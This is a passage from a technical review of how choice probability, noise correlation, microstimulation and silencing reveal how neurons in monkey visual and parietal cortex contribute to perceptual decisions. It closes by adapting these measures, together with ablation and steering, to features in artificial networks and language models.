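The 1992 and 1996 results allow a rough calculation. At a threshold of 82% correct, an MT neuron paired with an independent antineuron needs a d′ of 1.3, whereas the monkey's d′ is 1.8. If the neuron's threshold matches the monkey's, the test predicts a choice correlation of 1.3/1.8, or 0.71, and a choice probability of 0.83. A decision based only on the neuron and its antineuron would give the same choice probability. If that pair is already as sensitive as the monkey, adding other neurons would not improve an optimal read-out.

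The average neuron's threshold was 1.19 times the monkey's, which lowers the predicted choice correlation to 0.59 and choice probability to 0.78. The observed choice correlation of 0.11 is less than a fifth of the prediction.

Noise added after the population could explain the difference, as it could in the earlier calculation with averaged pools. If a share q of the variance of y comes from the recorded population and the rest comes from later noise, an otherwise optimal read-out produces choice correlations q times as large as the test predicts. Explaining the MT values this way would require a q of about 0.19, which means that about 80% of the noise in the decision would arise after MT and the population's read-out would be 2.3 times as sensitive as the monkey.

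Poor weights cannot explain choice correlations that fall below the prediction in every neuron the brain reads. Without later noise, the ratio of actual to predicted choice correlation averages exactly 1 across these neurons, whatever the weights are, when each neuron counts in proportion to the signal it contributes to y. In the table, equal averaging gives the sensitive neurons a ratio of 0.67 and the insensitive ones a ratio of 2. The sensitive half contributes three quarters of the signal, so the weighted average is 1.

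If poor weights explain the low choice probabilities in the MT sample, other neurons must have choice correlations above the prediction. The most likely candidates are neurons that are poorly suited to the stimulus but are still weighted too heavily. The best simulations from 1996 contained many such insensitive neurons. When Britten and colleagues rotated the axis of motion so that the recorded neurons were less useful, choice probabilities fell but stayed above 0.5, which is at least compatible with this idea.

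Much of the gap could be explained without any defect in the read-out if spikes are counted for longer than the monkey uses them. Suppose the monkey uses only the first 0.6 seconds of a two-second display and the neuron's noise is independent from moment to moment. Counting spikes for the full two seconds overstates the neuron's relevant d′ by a factor of 1.8. It also lowers the choice correlation by the same factor, because most of the spikes came too late to affect the choice. Together, these effects reduce the expected choice correlation from 0.59 to 0.18 and the choice probability from 0.78 to 0.58. A decision window of about 0.37 seconds would account for the entire gap.

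The 0.6-second figure comes from other monkeys, though, and such an early decision fits the steady choice signal of 1996 only if feedback maintained that signal. The formula for the choice correlation assumes that influence runs only from the neurons to the decision. With feedback, experimenters can still calculate a choice correlation from a choice probability, but they can no longer interpret it in terms of read-out weights alone.

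### Neurons with conflicting preferences

Gu, Angelaki and DeAngelis (2014), in *Contribution of correlated noise and selective decoding to choice probability measurements*, used neurons in MSTd to separate the effects of weights and shared noise. Monkeys judged whether they were moving slightly left or right of straight ahead, using visual motion, vestibular signals from the inner ear, or both. Congruent cells prefer the same direction of movement for both senses, while opposite cells prefer opposite directions.

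Opposite cells tended to have choice probabilities above 0.5 when the monkeys used vestibular signals but below 0.5 when they used vision. On visual trials, these cells therefore tended to fire more when the monkey chose the direction opposite to their visual preference. An optimal read-out of visual motion would not produce choice probabilities below 0.5, whatever the noise correlations are.

Two simple explanations could account for the unusual choice probabilities of opposite cells. The brain might ignore these cells, which would then predict choices only because they share noise with congruent cells that have the same vestibular preference. Or it might treat their activity as evidence for their vestibular preference, even when only visual information is available. Gu and colleagues simulated both possibilities with populations of 1,000 neurons, whose tuning they drew from 129 recorded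 cells, and each simulation reproduced these choice probabilities.

The two explanations require different noise correlations. The explanation based only on shared noise requires the noise correlation between cells to follow their vestibular preferences. In recordings from 127 pairs, the correlation depended about equally on visual and vestibular preferences. In a pair with one congruent and one opposite cell, these two influences largely cancel, leaving little shared noise to give the opposite cell a choice signal if it is not read out. A model that included both influences fitted significantly better. But few pairs combined a congruent and an opposite cell, so the evidence from those pairs alone is imprecise.

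The monkeys' thresholds also favoured the explanation in which the brain reads opposite cells:

| Information available | Monkeys | Model reading only congruent cells | Model also reading opposite cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vestibular | 2.03° | 2.16° | 2.33° |
| Visual | 2.12° | 1.24° | 2.40° |
| Both | 1.44° | 1.10° | 1.58° |

The model that read only congruent cells made the simulated animal much too sensitive to visual motion. The other model also read opposite cells but gave them less weight. Gu and colleagues could adjust this weight, but the same setting gave both realistic thresholds and realistic choice probabilities. This model also predicted that the opposite cells' choice probabilities would cluster around 0.5 when both senses were available, as they did in the recordings. The congruent-only model predicted that these choice probabilities would split into two groups.

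The choice probabilities from the single-sense tasks alone are not enough to infer the weights. When Gu and colleagues made the noise depend only on vestibular preferences and gave opposite cells some weight, the results looked much the same as when those cells had none. Inferring the weights also requires measured noise correlations and behavioural thresholds, and the assumption that a simple rule based on tuning captures the relevant noise in 1,000 neurons.

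### Noise that changes with the stimulus

These calculations use one Σ, but shared noise can change with the stimulus. Chicharro and colleagues studied gain fluctuations, which multiply the responses of many neurons by a common factor that varies from trial to trial. In their reanalysis of the MT data, these fluctuations accounted for 62% of a neuron's variability on average.

Suppose the monkey compares a pool that prefers rightward motion with one that prefers leftward motion. At 0% coherence, the pools respond equally on average, so increasing both responses by 10% leaves the difference near zero. When the dots move left or right, the pool that prefers that direction responds more, so the same increase widens the difference and favours a choice in that direction. The increase makes a neuron that prefers rightward motion fire more whichever way the dots move. Gain fluctuations therefore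 raise its choice correlation for rightward motion and lower it for leftward motion, although its read-out weight has not changed.

Chicharro and colleagues looked for this pattern in 107 MT neurons with enough trials across the full range of choices. They analysed neurons with average choice probabilities above and below 0.5 separately, because averaging the two groups together can hide how choice probability changes with the stimulus. In the 74 neurons above 0.5, choice probability increased when one answer became much more common, and it increased more for motion in the neuron's preferred direction. The threshold effect described earlier would produce an equal increase for both directions, so it cannot fully explain this result. The other 33 neurons showed no significant change.

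In the subgroup with the most lopsided pattern, neurons with stronger estimated gain fluctuations showed a steeper change in choice probability (r = 0.58). But the model predicted an average slope of 0.034, more than ten times the observed 0.002. Chicharro and colleagues attribute the overestimate partly to their assumption that all neurons share a single gain.

Combining choice probabilities from several coherences can therefore make read-out weights appear to have changed when only the mix of stimuli has changed. The same problem affects comparisons between brain areas if the experimenters tested them at different coherences. The safest choice probabilities for the optimal-weight test come from trials at 0% coherence, where both answers are about equally common and gain fluctuations largely cancel in the decision.

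## Stimulating and silencing neurons during the task

Experimenters can rule out feedback as the source of a link between a neuron and the choice by changing the neuron's activity on randomly chosen trials. Any difference in the choices must then be an effect of the change. Cicmil and Krug (2015), in *Playing the electric light orchestra*, describe a case in which recordings alone would mislead. Some neurons in visual cortex respond consistently to disparity in patterns whose dots are bright in one eye and dark in the other. These patterns produce no coherent impression of depth, so perception apparently does not use the neurons' depth signal.

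### Reading a shift and a change in slope

Suppose the evidence on one trial is ax plus noise with a standard deviation of σ. Here x is the coherence, counted as negative for leftward motion, and a is the evidence that each percent of coherence adds. The observer answers "right" when the evidence exceeds a criterion k. If an intervention adds a constant amount b to the evidence, then

P("right") = Φ[(ax + b − k) / σ].

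The added evidence shifts the psychometric function horizontally by b/a, the equivalent change in coherence, without changing its steepness, a/σ. An intervention that lowers a by removing signal, or raises σ by adding noise, makes the curve shallower.

Because b and k appear only as a difference, lowering the criterion by b produces the same curve as adding b to the evidence. Distinguishing the two requires further controls.

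A shallower slope is also ambiguous. If a stimulating current adds evidence that varies from trial to trial with a standard deviation equal to σ, the slope falls by 29% even though no neuron has lost its signal.

### Stimulating clusters of neurons in MT

MT suits this kind of experiment because neurons with similar preferred directions lie together in columns. In 1990, Salzman, Britten and Newsome looked for sites where the preferred direction stayed the same over at least 150 micrometres of electrode travel. They matched the dots to the neurons at the site, as in the recording experiments. On a random half of the trials, they passed 10-microampere pulses through the electrode at 200 per second while the dots were visible. Because the order was random, the monkey couldn't anticipate the current, and any change in its motivation affected trials with and without current.

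Newsome and colleagues tested 62 sites in three monkeys. The current had a significant effect at 18 of 38 sites in one monkey, 9 of 16 in another and 3 of 8 in the third. At 29 of these 30 sites, it shifted choices towards the neurons' preferred direction. The two shifts quoted earlier, equivalent to 7.7% and 20.1% coherence, corresponded to 43 and 118 additional choices of the preferred direction. In a larger series, described in *Microstimulation in visual area MT* (1992), Salzman, Murasugi and colleagues found significant effects in 89 of 139 experiments, 86 of them towards the preferred direction. The direction of the effect is thus very consistent, although many sites showed no significant effect.

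Several findings suggest that the current added evidence about motion. Newsome and colleagues describe two sites that were only 250 micrometres apart but had opposite preferred directions, and stimulating them biased the same monkey's choices in opposite directions. When the dots lay outside the receptive field of the stimulated neurons, the effect shrank greatly or disappeared. If the current had only made one eye movement more attractive, it should have worked wherever the dots were.

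Response times fit the same account. Ditterich, Mazurek and Shadlen (2003) let monkeys answer when they were ready and found that stimulating MT sped up choices in the preferred direction and slowed choices in the opposite direction. They inferred that the brain compares the evidence for the two directions as that evidence accumulates. But a monkey biased towards one answer at the start of each stimulated trial could show a similar pattern, so the receptive-field control is the better argument against a simple bias.

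Equivalent coherence is hard to interpret without knowing how sensitive the monkey is. *A Causal Role for V5/MT Neurons Coding Motion-Disparity Conjunctions* compares the shift caused by stimulation with the spread of the psychometric function, in an experiment where monkeys judged a rotating cylinder made of dots. At the sites with significant effects in one monkey, the curve shifted by 0.66 of its standard deviation. If the monkey would otherwise give the "preferred" answer 50% of the time, a shift of that size raises this to about 75%. The experimenters also fitted the data twice, first letting only the curve's position change and then letting its slope change too, which is a direct way to look for a loss of sensitivity.

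### From clusters to single cells

None of these experiments tests a single neuron. Newsome and colleagues estimated from earlier measurements that their current directly activated neurons up to about 85 micrometres from the electrode tip. A sphere of that radius (0.0026 cubic millimetres) contains roughly 130 to 260 neurons, assuming 50,000 to 100,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, a plausible range for monkey cortex. The number of activated neurons is unknown because the current can also excite passing nerve fibres and its effects can spread to connected cells.

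We can use the earlier pooling model to estimate the effect of stimulating one MT neuron. Suppose the monkey compares the averages of two opposing pools, each with 100 neurons and a noise correlation of 0.12, and the experimenter raises one neuron's response by three standard deviations. Its pool's average rises by 0.03 of a single neuron's standard deviation, while the difference between the pools has a standard deviation of 0.51 in the same units. At 0% coherence, the share of "preferred" choices would increase from 50% to 52.4%. This increase would reach twice its standard error after about 3,600 trials with stimulation and 3,600 without. Removing the neuron would be even harder to detect, since it would reduce the pool's sensitivity by less than 0.1%.

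Stimulating a single cell can nonetheless have a measurable effect in a simpler task. Houweling and Brecht (2008), in *Behavioural report of single neuron stimulation in somatosensory cortex*, trained rats to respond whenever they detected a weak current in the part of the cortex that receives signals from the whiskers. They then placed a fine electrode beside one cell and made it fire a short train of spikes. The rats responded more often than on trials without stimulation, and on average the spikes induced a response on about 5% of trials. The effect varied greatly from cell to cell. It was weak for cells that appeared to be excitatory, and stronger but more variable for those that appeared to be inhibitory.

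Dalgleish, Russell and colleagues (2020), in *How many neurons are sufficient for perception of cortical activity?*, used light to control which excitatory neurons to activate, and how many, in the whisker cortex of mice that had learned to report the stimulation. Plotting the detection rate against the number of activated neurons gives a steep psychometric function, with the number of neurons in place of coherence. The mice needed about 14 active neurons to detect the stimulation, and their performance levelled off at about 37. Activating the chosen neurons also suppressed their neighbours, so the signal the mice detected was not just the sum of the added spikes.

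Both experiments measure how little artificial activity an animal can learn to notice, not how much each cell contributes to judging a natural stimulus. The training may matter a great deal, since Cicmil and Krug report that monkeys seem to need specific training before they can detect stimulation of visual areas beyond V1. The MT experiments have the opposite strengths and weaknesses, because they express the effect in units of the natural stimulus but don't show how many cells were involved.

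### Strong choice signals and weak effects of silencing

In *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016) compared MT with the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) and found that silencing the area with higher choice probabilities impaired performance less. This is the opposite of what we would expect if choice probability measured a neuron's influence. Many LIP neurons fire when a monkey prepares to look at a particular place. While the monkey judges motion, their activity ramps up or down, more steeply for stronger motion, as if tracking the accumulated evidence.

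After recording from both areas in two monkeys, Katz and colleagues injected muscimol, a drug that silences cell bodies but not passing fibres. The drug affected a sphere about 2.5 millimetres in radius, roughly 25,000 times the volume that the stimulating current reached in MT. They used electrodes beside the injection to confirm that the neurons had stopped firing.

| | MT | LIP |
|---|---|---|
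| Mean choice probability | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Silencing experiments | 6 | 21 |
| Reduction in slope | 68.5% | 3.7% (not significant) |

With MT silenced, the monkeys needed about three times as much motion to perform equally well. They recovered within the same session when the experimenters moved the stimulus to a part of the visual field that the drug had not affected, which rules out drowsiness as the cause. Silencing LIP did not shift the psychometric curve. The drug did work in LIP, because the monkeys chose the target on the affected side less often when they were free to pick either of two remembered targets.

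LIP might still contribute to the decision if other neurons carry the same information. In the pooling model with a noise correlation of 0.12 and two opposing pools of 100 neurons each, silencing half of each pool reduces sensitivity by only 3%, and silencing 90% reduces it by 21%, provided that the read-out ignores the silent cells. The silenced neurons could therefore normally contribute a lot to the decision even though Katz and colleagues measured only a small loss, as long as enough similar neurons remain active.

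There is also evidence that changing LIP activity can change choices. Hanks, Ditterich and Shadlen stimulated clusters of LIP neurons during a motion task, and the monkeys chose the target in those neurons' response field more often and more quickly. Katz and colleagues object that the current could have activated connected areas.

Silencing neurons can also help identify the source of a choice signal. *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex* describes experiments on MT and on V4, an area that responds to shape. The experimenters calculated choice probabilities from local field potentials, the slow electrical signals around an electrode, before and after they stopped the local neurons from firing. Any part of the choice signal that remains after silencing cannot come from those neurons' spikes.

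### Compensation after silencing

Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022, *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*) suspected that other neurons take over when LIP is silenced. They mapped the part of LIP in one hemisphere that stays active while a monkey plans an eye movement, then silenced about 1.5 times as much cortex as Katz and colleagues had. Two monkeys judged the direction of moving dots and two judged which of two flashes came first.

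In the first 100 trials after silencing, all four monkeys chose the target on the affected side less often. This bias faded over a few hundred trials and had almost disappeared after 500, although the neurons were still silent. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, the bias also weakened from one session to the next. In a simple test at the end of the experiment, two of these monkeys still preferred treats on the unaffected side, so their judgements in the trained task had recovered without a general recovery from the loss of LIP.

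Jeurissen and colleagues argue that Katz and colleagues silenced only some of the relevant neurons, which weakened the effect and let the remaining neurons compensate faster. They add that the moving elements in that experiment were easy to see, which may have discouraged the monkeys from accumulating evidence over time. However, Katz and colleagues looked for signs of compensation both within and across sessions and found none. In six experiments, they also placed both targets on the affected side to make the opposite hemisphere less useful, and still found no clear impairment. Compensation could therefore explain their result only if it happened too fast for these checks to detect.

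The two experiments disagree more about bias than about sensitivity. Even in the experiments by Jeurissen and colleagues, silencing LIP had no consistent effect on the slope. They point out that LIP in the other hemisphere still represents the evidence for both choices. If both hemispheres carry the same accumulated evidence with the same noise, losing one produces only a bias, which the monkey can correct by moving its criterion. The initial bias shows that LIP influences which target the monkey chooses, but not that the brain needs LIP to judge the motion.

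Monkeys also compensate for the loss of MT, although silencing it has a large effect. In the lesion experiments that Newsome and colleagues describe, a monkey with damage to 2 or 3 square millimetres of MT returned to its former motion thresholds within a week of daily practice. Another monkey, which lost all of MT in one hemisphere, had a permanent deficit, though a smaller one than in the first week. Jeurissen and colleagues cite an experiment in which monkeys compensated for the suppression of MT neurons even within single trials. Measuring soon after silencing is therefore more likely to reveal what the area normally contributes.

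### Inferring the weights of two areas

Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues combined choice correlations with the effects of silencing to estimate how much the brain relies on the ventral intraparietal area (VIP) and on MSTd when monkeys judge the direction of their own movement. Neurons in the two areas had similar thresholds, but VIP neurons predicted the monkeys' choices much better. Yet silencing MSTd raised the monkeys' thresholds, while silencing VIP had no significant effect on them.

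The method assumes that each area provides one estimate of the direction of movement, and that the brain multiplies the MSTd estimate by a_M and the VIP estimate by a_V, then adds them. Recordings provide a multiplier β for each area, the ratio of its measured choice correlations to those that optimal weights would produce. When the monkeys relied on vestibular signals, β was 1.11 for MSTd, not significantly different from 1, and 2.37 for VIP. These values rule out an optimal combination of the two areas, at least if influence runs only from the neurons to the decision.

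If the two estimates have independent noise, an area's β is proportional to its weight times the variance of its estimate. Silencing one area leaves only the other's estimate, so the squared threshold ϑ² measured after silencing is the variance of the estimate that remains. Dividing one β by the other and rearranging gives

a_M / a_V = (β_M / β_V) · (ϑ²_MSTd silenced / ϑ²_VIP silenced).

Neither recording nor silencing alone can determine the weights, because each provides only one of the two ratios. When the areas share noise, the formula also needs a term for their covariance.

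Nobody had measured the noise shared between MSTd and VIP, so Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues considered two possibilities. In the "extensive information" model, information keeps growing as neurons are added. The brain must read mainly the noisiest shared pattern in each area for this model to explain choice correlations as large as those measured. In the "limited information" model, both areas contain information-limiting correlations. The table gives the median estimates for vestibular signals, with threshold changes calculated from the estimated weights and noise.

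| | Extensive information | Limited information |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred weight of MSTd relative to VIP | 0.8 | 14 |
| Best relative weight, ignoring sign | 2.8 | 9 |
| Threshold after silencing VIP, relative to before | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Threshold after silencing MSTd, relative to before | 1.6 | 2.6 |

Both models reproduce the puzzling result that silencing VIP makes little difference. With extensive information, the brain gives the noisier VIP estimate too much weight, so the reduction in noise from silencing VIP makes up for the lost signal. With limited information, VIP has so little weight that silencing it hardly matters, and its neurons predict the choice because they share noise with MSTd. The best read-out in this case would subtract a small part of the VIP estimate to cancel some of that noise. The evidence that the brain gives VIP too little weight is weaker than the medians suggest,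 because the ranges around them (14 and 9) overlap.

The limited-information account looks more plausible. Its read-out recovers about 79% of the available information, compared with about 0.25% for the extensive-information account with 1,000 neurons. The extensive-information account also works only if MSTd and VIP share almost no noise. If their noise were even weakly correlated, silencing VIP should noticeably improve the monkey's performance, which the experiments did not find. However, the extensive-information account predicted the effects of silencing from neural recordings alone, whereas the limited-information account used the thresholds after silencing to estimate its noise.

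Recording from MSTd while VIP is silenced would separate the two accounts. Choice correlations in MSTd should more than double if information is extensive but stay roughly the same if it is limited. The calculation assumes that silencing one area does not change how the brain reads the other, so compensation could spoil this test. Both accounts also face a problem with feedback. The direction of VIP's strong choice signals is only weakly linked to the neurons' stimulus preferences, which suggests that the signals are feedback from the decision. If so, VIP could have a weight of zero and still predict the choice better than MSTd.

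## How to run the same test on one feature of an artificial network

A neuron's response varies even when the same dots appear again, and choice probability depends on that variation. Most artificial networks have no equivalent variation. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) points out that a deterministic model given the same input twice computes the same activations and logits (the scores it assigns to possible answers).

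The answers can still vary, because the software often picks them at random with probabilities that depend on the logits. If the first of two answers has a logit L higher than the second, its probability is 1/(1 + exp(−L/T)), where T is the temperature setting. But the software makes this random draw after the network has computed all its features. Suppose an experimenter runs one input 1,000 times and gets 600 "left" and 400 "right" answers. Every feature has the same activation on all 1,000 runs, so every comparison between a "left" run and a "right" run is a tie, and the choice probability is exactly 0.5, even for a feature that completely determines the logits.

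To test the covariation claim, the experimenter therefore needs variation that arises at or before the feature. The experimenter can get this variation in several ways, and the method affects what "choice probability" and "noise correlation" mean.

### Different inputs at one evidence level

Kumaran and colleagues used inputs that carry equal evidence but differ in other ways. In one task, a model judged which of two patches of visual noise had the higher contrast. The evidence was the difference in contrast, and each trial used a new random pattern. In another task, the model judged which of two cities had more people, and the evidence was the logarithm of the population ratio.

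With this method, choice probability measures whether, among inputs that should be equally difficult, a feature is more active for those that lead to one answer. Noise correlation measures whether two features respond together to the irrelevant differences between those inputs, so it depends partly on the test set. If two features are correlated only because both respond to an object's position, fixing the position removes the correlation.

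The main confound is that inputs at the same nominal level may carry different amounts of real evidence. Suppose the real evidence within a level has a standard deviation of 0.5, and that a feature and the logit difference both follow it, each with independent variation of standard deviation 1. Their correlation is then 0.25/1.25 = 0.2, which gives a choice probability of 0.59 even if the feature has no influence on the answer. Britten and colleagues could rule this out by repeating the same pattern of dots, but repeating an input to a deterministic network removes all the variation.

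Comparing the average inputs that preceded each answer, as Nienborg and Cumming did with disparity, can reveal some of the hidden evidence. Haefner and colleagues call the difference between these averages a classification image. Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026), in *Counting on Thinking*, used a related method when they showed language models one letter at a time and asked which of two target letters had appeared more often. Their measure of evidence, which they also call coherence, is the difference between the two counts divided by their sum. With 40 letters and a coherence of 0.10, one letter appears 22 times and the other 18. The order is random, and when the models answered directly, the last few letters affected the answer most. Two sequences with identical counts could therefore favour different answers, and a feature that responds only to the latest letters would covary with the answer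 without representing the count.

Xue and colleagues measured this unevenness with a regression that predicts the difference between the answers' scores from the letter at each position. An experimenter could fit the same regression to a feature and then correlate its residuals with those of the score difference. In a deterministic network, these residuals still come from the input, so the "noise" is variation in the input that the experimenter has not modelled.

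### Injected noise

The experimenter can also add noise inside the network, and a convenient way is to leave dropout on during the test. Dropout is a training technique that sets randomly chosen units to zero, so repeats of the same input produce different activations. *Categorical Perception* (2020) compares dropout to the irregular firing of neurons, because both produce more noise when activity is higher. The resemblance is only approximate, because the standard deviation of dropout noise grows in proportion to a unit's activation, while that of an irregular (Poisson) spike count grows only with the square root of the average count. For example, if dropout keeps each unit with probability 0.9 and scales up the remaining ones to preserve the average, the standard deviation is one third of the unit's activation.

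Because injected noise is random, differences between inputs cannot explain a choice probability above 0.5. If the noise enters only at the feature, choice probability measures the feature's influence on the answer, much as an intervention does. If the noise enters at an earlier layer, it can also reach the answer by other routes, so the feature may have a high choice probability only because the same noise affects both the feature and the answer.

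Noise correlation is harder to interpret because the experimenter decides which units share noise. Dropout can silence units separately or in groups, and normally distributed noise can have any pattern of correlations (*ASNI*, 2019). In *Convolutional Neural Networks Regularized by Correlated Noise*, Dutta, Tripp and Taylor (2018) imitated the cortex by making the correlation depend on the distance between units and on what they respond to. Measuring noise correlation in the layer that receives the noise therefore mostly recovers the experimenter's settings. In later layers, the correlation also depends on the network's connections.

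A network trained without noise may behave unusually when noise is added, so the experimenter should check that its psychometric function doesn't change much. A network with random units built in avoids this problem. *Inferring response times of perceptual decisions with Poisson variational autoencoders* (2025) describes one that gives different answers and response times to repeated presentations of the same image. For such a network, choice probability and noise correlation mean the same as they do for neurons.

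### Generated text

A language model that reasons in writing before it answers provides another source of variation. Because the model samples its text, two runs on the same question can produce different reasoning, which affects the features it computes when it answers. Choice probability then measures how a feature relates to the answer across runs with different reasoning. Noise correlation reflects the variation two features share because both depend on the text.

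The text may already contain the answer. A feature that responds to the written words "so it must be left" would predict the choice almost perfectly without supplying any evidence for it. Feedback from a decision in the brain creates a similar problem.

Kumaran and colleagues stopped one model's reasoning at 90% of its length and asked for an answer, because the logit difference saturates once the model has written its answer. But the model may have revealed its answer well before the 90% mark. Xue and colleagues marked the first statement that names the eventual answer in their examples of reasoning. Measuring the feature before the first such statement would be safer, although earlier sentences may still hint at the answer.

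### What becomes easier

*Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018) lists several advantages of artificial networks. Experimenters can record every unit's response to any input, know the strength of every connection, and silence or change units precisely. They can also calculate gradients, which show how a small change in one quantity affects another.

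The direction of influence is also clearer. In a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, information passes from earlier to later layers and from earlier to later positions in the text. If the model answers with the first word it generates, a decision that forms in a late layer cannot affect a feature in an earlier layer before the answer is complete.

In a network, experimenters can observe something close to the decision variable, the weighted sum y in the earlier formulas. The method of Wohrer and Machens assumes that experimenters see the animal's percept on every trial, and the logit difference L is a good substitute for that percept. Kumaran and colleagues found that L behaved like a decision variable in simple tasks, and that at a fixed evidence level the model was more often correct when L was further from zero. Experimenters can therefore calculate a choice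 correlation from the feature and L without first estimating a choice probability.

Read-out weights, which are so hard to infer in animals, can come from gradients. The local read-out weight of feature k is

gₖ = ∂L/∂fₖ,

where fₖ is the feature's activation. It tells us how much L changes for each small unit of feature k added to the layer, with all other features in that layer held constant. Standard software calculates it by working backwards from L.

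This is more direct than fitting weights to the choices. *Primate-like perceptual decision making emerges through deep recurrent reinforcement learning* (2026), for example, trains a classifier to predict an artificial agent's choices from all the units in one layer. This shows how well the layer predicts the choice, but the classifier's weights may differ from the network's. With limited data, a classifier can give weight to units that don't affect the network's choice if they share noise with units that do.

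A gradient is accurate only for small changes. Suppose L = tanh(3f), a curve that rises steeply and then flattens. At f = 1 the gradient is only 0.03, yet removing the feature reduces L from 0.995 to 0. A common shortcut estimates the effect of ablation by multiplying the gradient by the activation, which gives 0.03 and misses nearly all of the drop. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, used this shortcut to find neurons specialised for particular languages. When they ranked the neurons by another method, one difference between languages reversed direction.

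With these weights, an experimenter can split a feature's covariance with L into the same two parts as a neuron's covariance with y. If L is approximately a weighted sum of the features in one layer, then at a fixed evidence level

Cov(fₖ, L) = gₖ · Var(fₖ) + Σⱼ gⱼ · Cov(fₖ, fⱼ),

where the first term is the feature's own contribution and the sum covers all the other features. The total should match the measured covariance. A large mismatch would mean that the weighted sum is a poor approximation, or that the features leave out an important part of the layer's activity, as they may if a sparse autoencoder reproduces the layer imperfectly.

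### The procedure

The steps below combine the neuroscience designs with controls from research on language models. They are not an established protocol.

1. Build a graded task in which a rule determines the evidence, such as the logarithm of the ratio of two numbers. Check that the model's accuracy actually rises by degrees. Include versions with the answer labels swapped or the question reversed, because a preference for the word "yes" would otherwise look like a criterion on the evidence.

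2. Choose the feature, the layer and the position in the text on separate data. Suppose an experimenter screens 10,000 features that have no sensitivity at all, using 50 inputs from each category. By luck alone, the best of them will have an apparent d′ of about 0.8. For a representative model, Wu and colleagues found that the d′ of single neurons selected for particular concepts fell from about 6 on the data used to select them to about 2 on new data.

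3. Measure the psychometric and neurometric functions on the same inputs and fit them with the same formula. Take the answer with the higher logit instead of sampling one. If the model sees one input and chooses between two answers, convert the feature's activation into an answer with a single criterion. Adding an imaginary antineuron would lower the feature's threshold by a factor of about 1.4.

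4. Calculate the correlation between the feature and L separately at each evidence level. With n inputs, the standard error is about 1/√n, so about 330 inputs are enough for a choice correlation of 0.11, the typical value in MT, to be twice its standard error.

5. Calculate the feature's covariance with the other features on the same inputs, again within each evidence level. Use the gradient weights to separate the feature's own contribution from what it shares with other features.

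6. Ablate the feature, then steer it in both directions at several strengths. Refit the psychometric function each time and compare the results with those for random directions.

7. Repeat the measurements with new inputs and new wordings. If the feature comes from a sparse autoencoder, also look for it in a second autoencoder trained from different random starting values.

The tool-use test in Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, is a good example of a rule-based evidence scale. It describes a situation and asks whether using a certain tool would be wise. The state of a room, for instance, is a number v, with 0 as the goal, and the tool changes that number by m. The evidence for "yes" is

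|v| − |v + m|,

which is how much closer the tool brings the room to its goal. A humidifier that adds 2 to a very dry room at −2 has a score of +2. In a dangerously wet room at +3, the same humidifier has a score of −2. Someone who knows what a humidifier does still has to take account of the room's state to answer correctly.

Dong and colleagues fit a logistic curve to the share of "yes" answers. The slope measures sensitivity, and the point where the curve crosses 50% is the criterion. In their test, however, the models responded mostly to the sign of the evidence and hardly at all to its size. Behaviour may not be graded even when the rule provides a graded scale, so the check in the first step is necessary.

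They also asked questions in reversed form, such as whether using the tool would be a mistake. Once the answers are recoded, a preference for "no" raises the measured criterion in the original version and lowers it in the reversed one. The average of the two criteria is therefore the criterion on the evidence, and half their difference is the preference for "no".

### Making the interventions comparable

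Ablation should remove only the feature's contribution to the layer's activity. If the experimenter replaces the whole layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction, reconstruction errors may also affect the network's answer. Setting the feature to its average is usually safer than setting it to zero, because zeroing a feature that averages 5 removes a constant amount of evidence as well as the signal, which shifts the criterion.

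The natural unit for steering is the change in the feature's activation per step of evidence. If activation normally rises by 0.5 per step, adding 0.5 should shift the psychometric function by one step when the answer depends on that feature alone. This is the network version of equivalent coherence. As with stimulation in MT, a sideways shift could also mean that steering biases the network towards one answer regardless of the evidence. If the shift instead reflects a change in evidence, steering should have little effect on unrelated questions that use the same answer words.

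*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) shows another way to separate the two possibilities when a model can decline to answer. It estimates how much steering changes the model's confidence on each trial, which corresponds to changed evidence, and how much steering changes the chance of declining at a given confidence, which corresponds to a changed decision rule.

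Random directions show how much of the effect any disturbance of the same size would produce, but studies define "the same size" differently. Wu and colleagues scale each addition to a fixed fraction of the length of the layer's activation vector, which makes doses comparable across models. *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026) instead matches random directions by how much the network's activity naturally varies along them. A change of one unit is small along a direction where activity normally varies by ten units, but large where it varies by a tenth of a unit. Using both kinds of control would be best.

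The number of random directions also limits how strong the evidence can be. A feature that is no different from random directions still has a 1 in 11 chance of having the largest effect when compared with ten of them. Reducing that chance to 1 in 20 requires at least 19 random directions.

Very strong steering disrupts the network's output. *Leverage Is Not Reach* (2026) describes a window for steering single neurons, between the strength that controls behaviour and the strength at which the output collapses. The useful window is narrower for a test of graded sensitivity, because the added activation should stay within the range that natural inputs produce.

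### One feature under three read-outs

Suppose features A and B each equal the evidence plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, and their noise correlation is 0.5. The network outputs "yes" when the quantity in the first column of the table is above zero. The experimenter tests only A, using a criterion of zero.

| The answer depends on | A's threshold relative to behaviour | A's choice probability | Share of A's covariance with the read-out that comes from its own weight | Loss of d′ after ablating A | Shift after adding 1 to A, in units of evidence |
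|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B only | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| A only | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Average of A and B | 1.15 | 0.92 | 67% | 13% | 0.5 |

When the network uses only B, A has no effect on the answer, yet A's threshold matches behaviour perfectly and its choice probability is far higher than the 0.55 typical of MT neurons. A's choice correlation of 0.5 with the read-out comes entirely from the noise it shares with B.

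The test for optimal weights detects suboptimal weights in only some cases. Since A and the network have the same threshold, optimal weights would produce a choice correlation of 1, but the actual value is 0.5. When the network uses only A, however, A passes the test even though averaging both features would be better. The gradient weights distinguish these cases, and ablation confirms the result.

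When the network averages the two features, A provides half of the signal, but removing it reduces d′ by only 13% because ablation also lowers the standard deviation of the noise from 0.87 to 0.50. For two stimuli one unit of evidence apart, d′ falls from 1.15 to 1.00. Ablating B alone would also reduce d′ by only 13%, but ablating both features would remove all sensitivity. Steering measures A's weight more directly, because adding one unit to A shifts the curve by half a unit of evidence.

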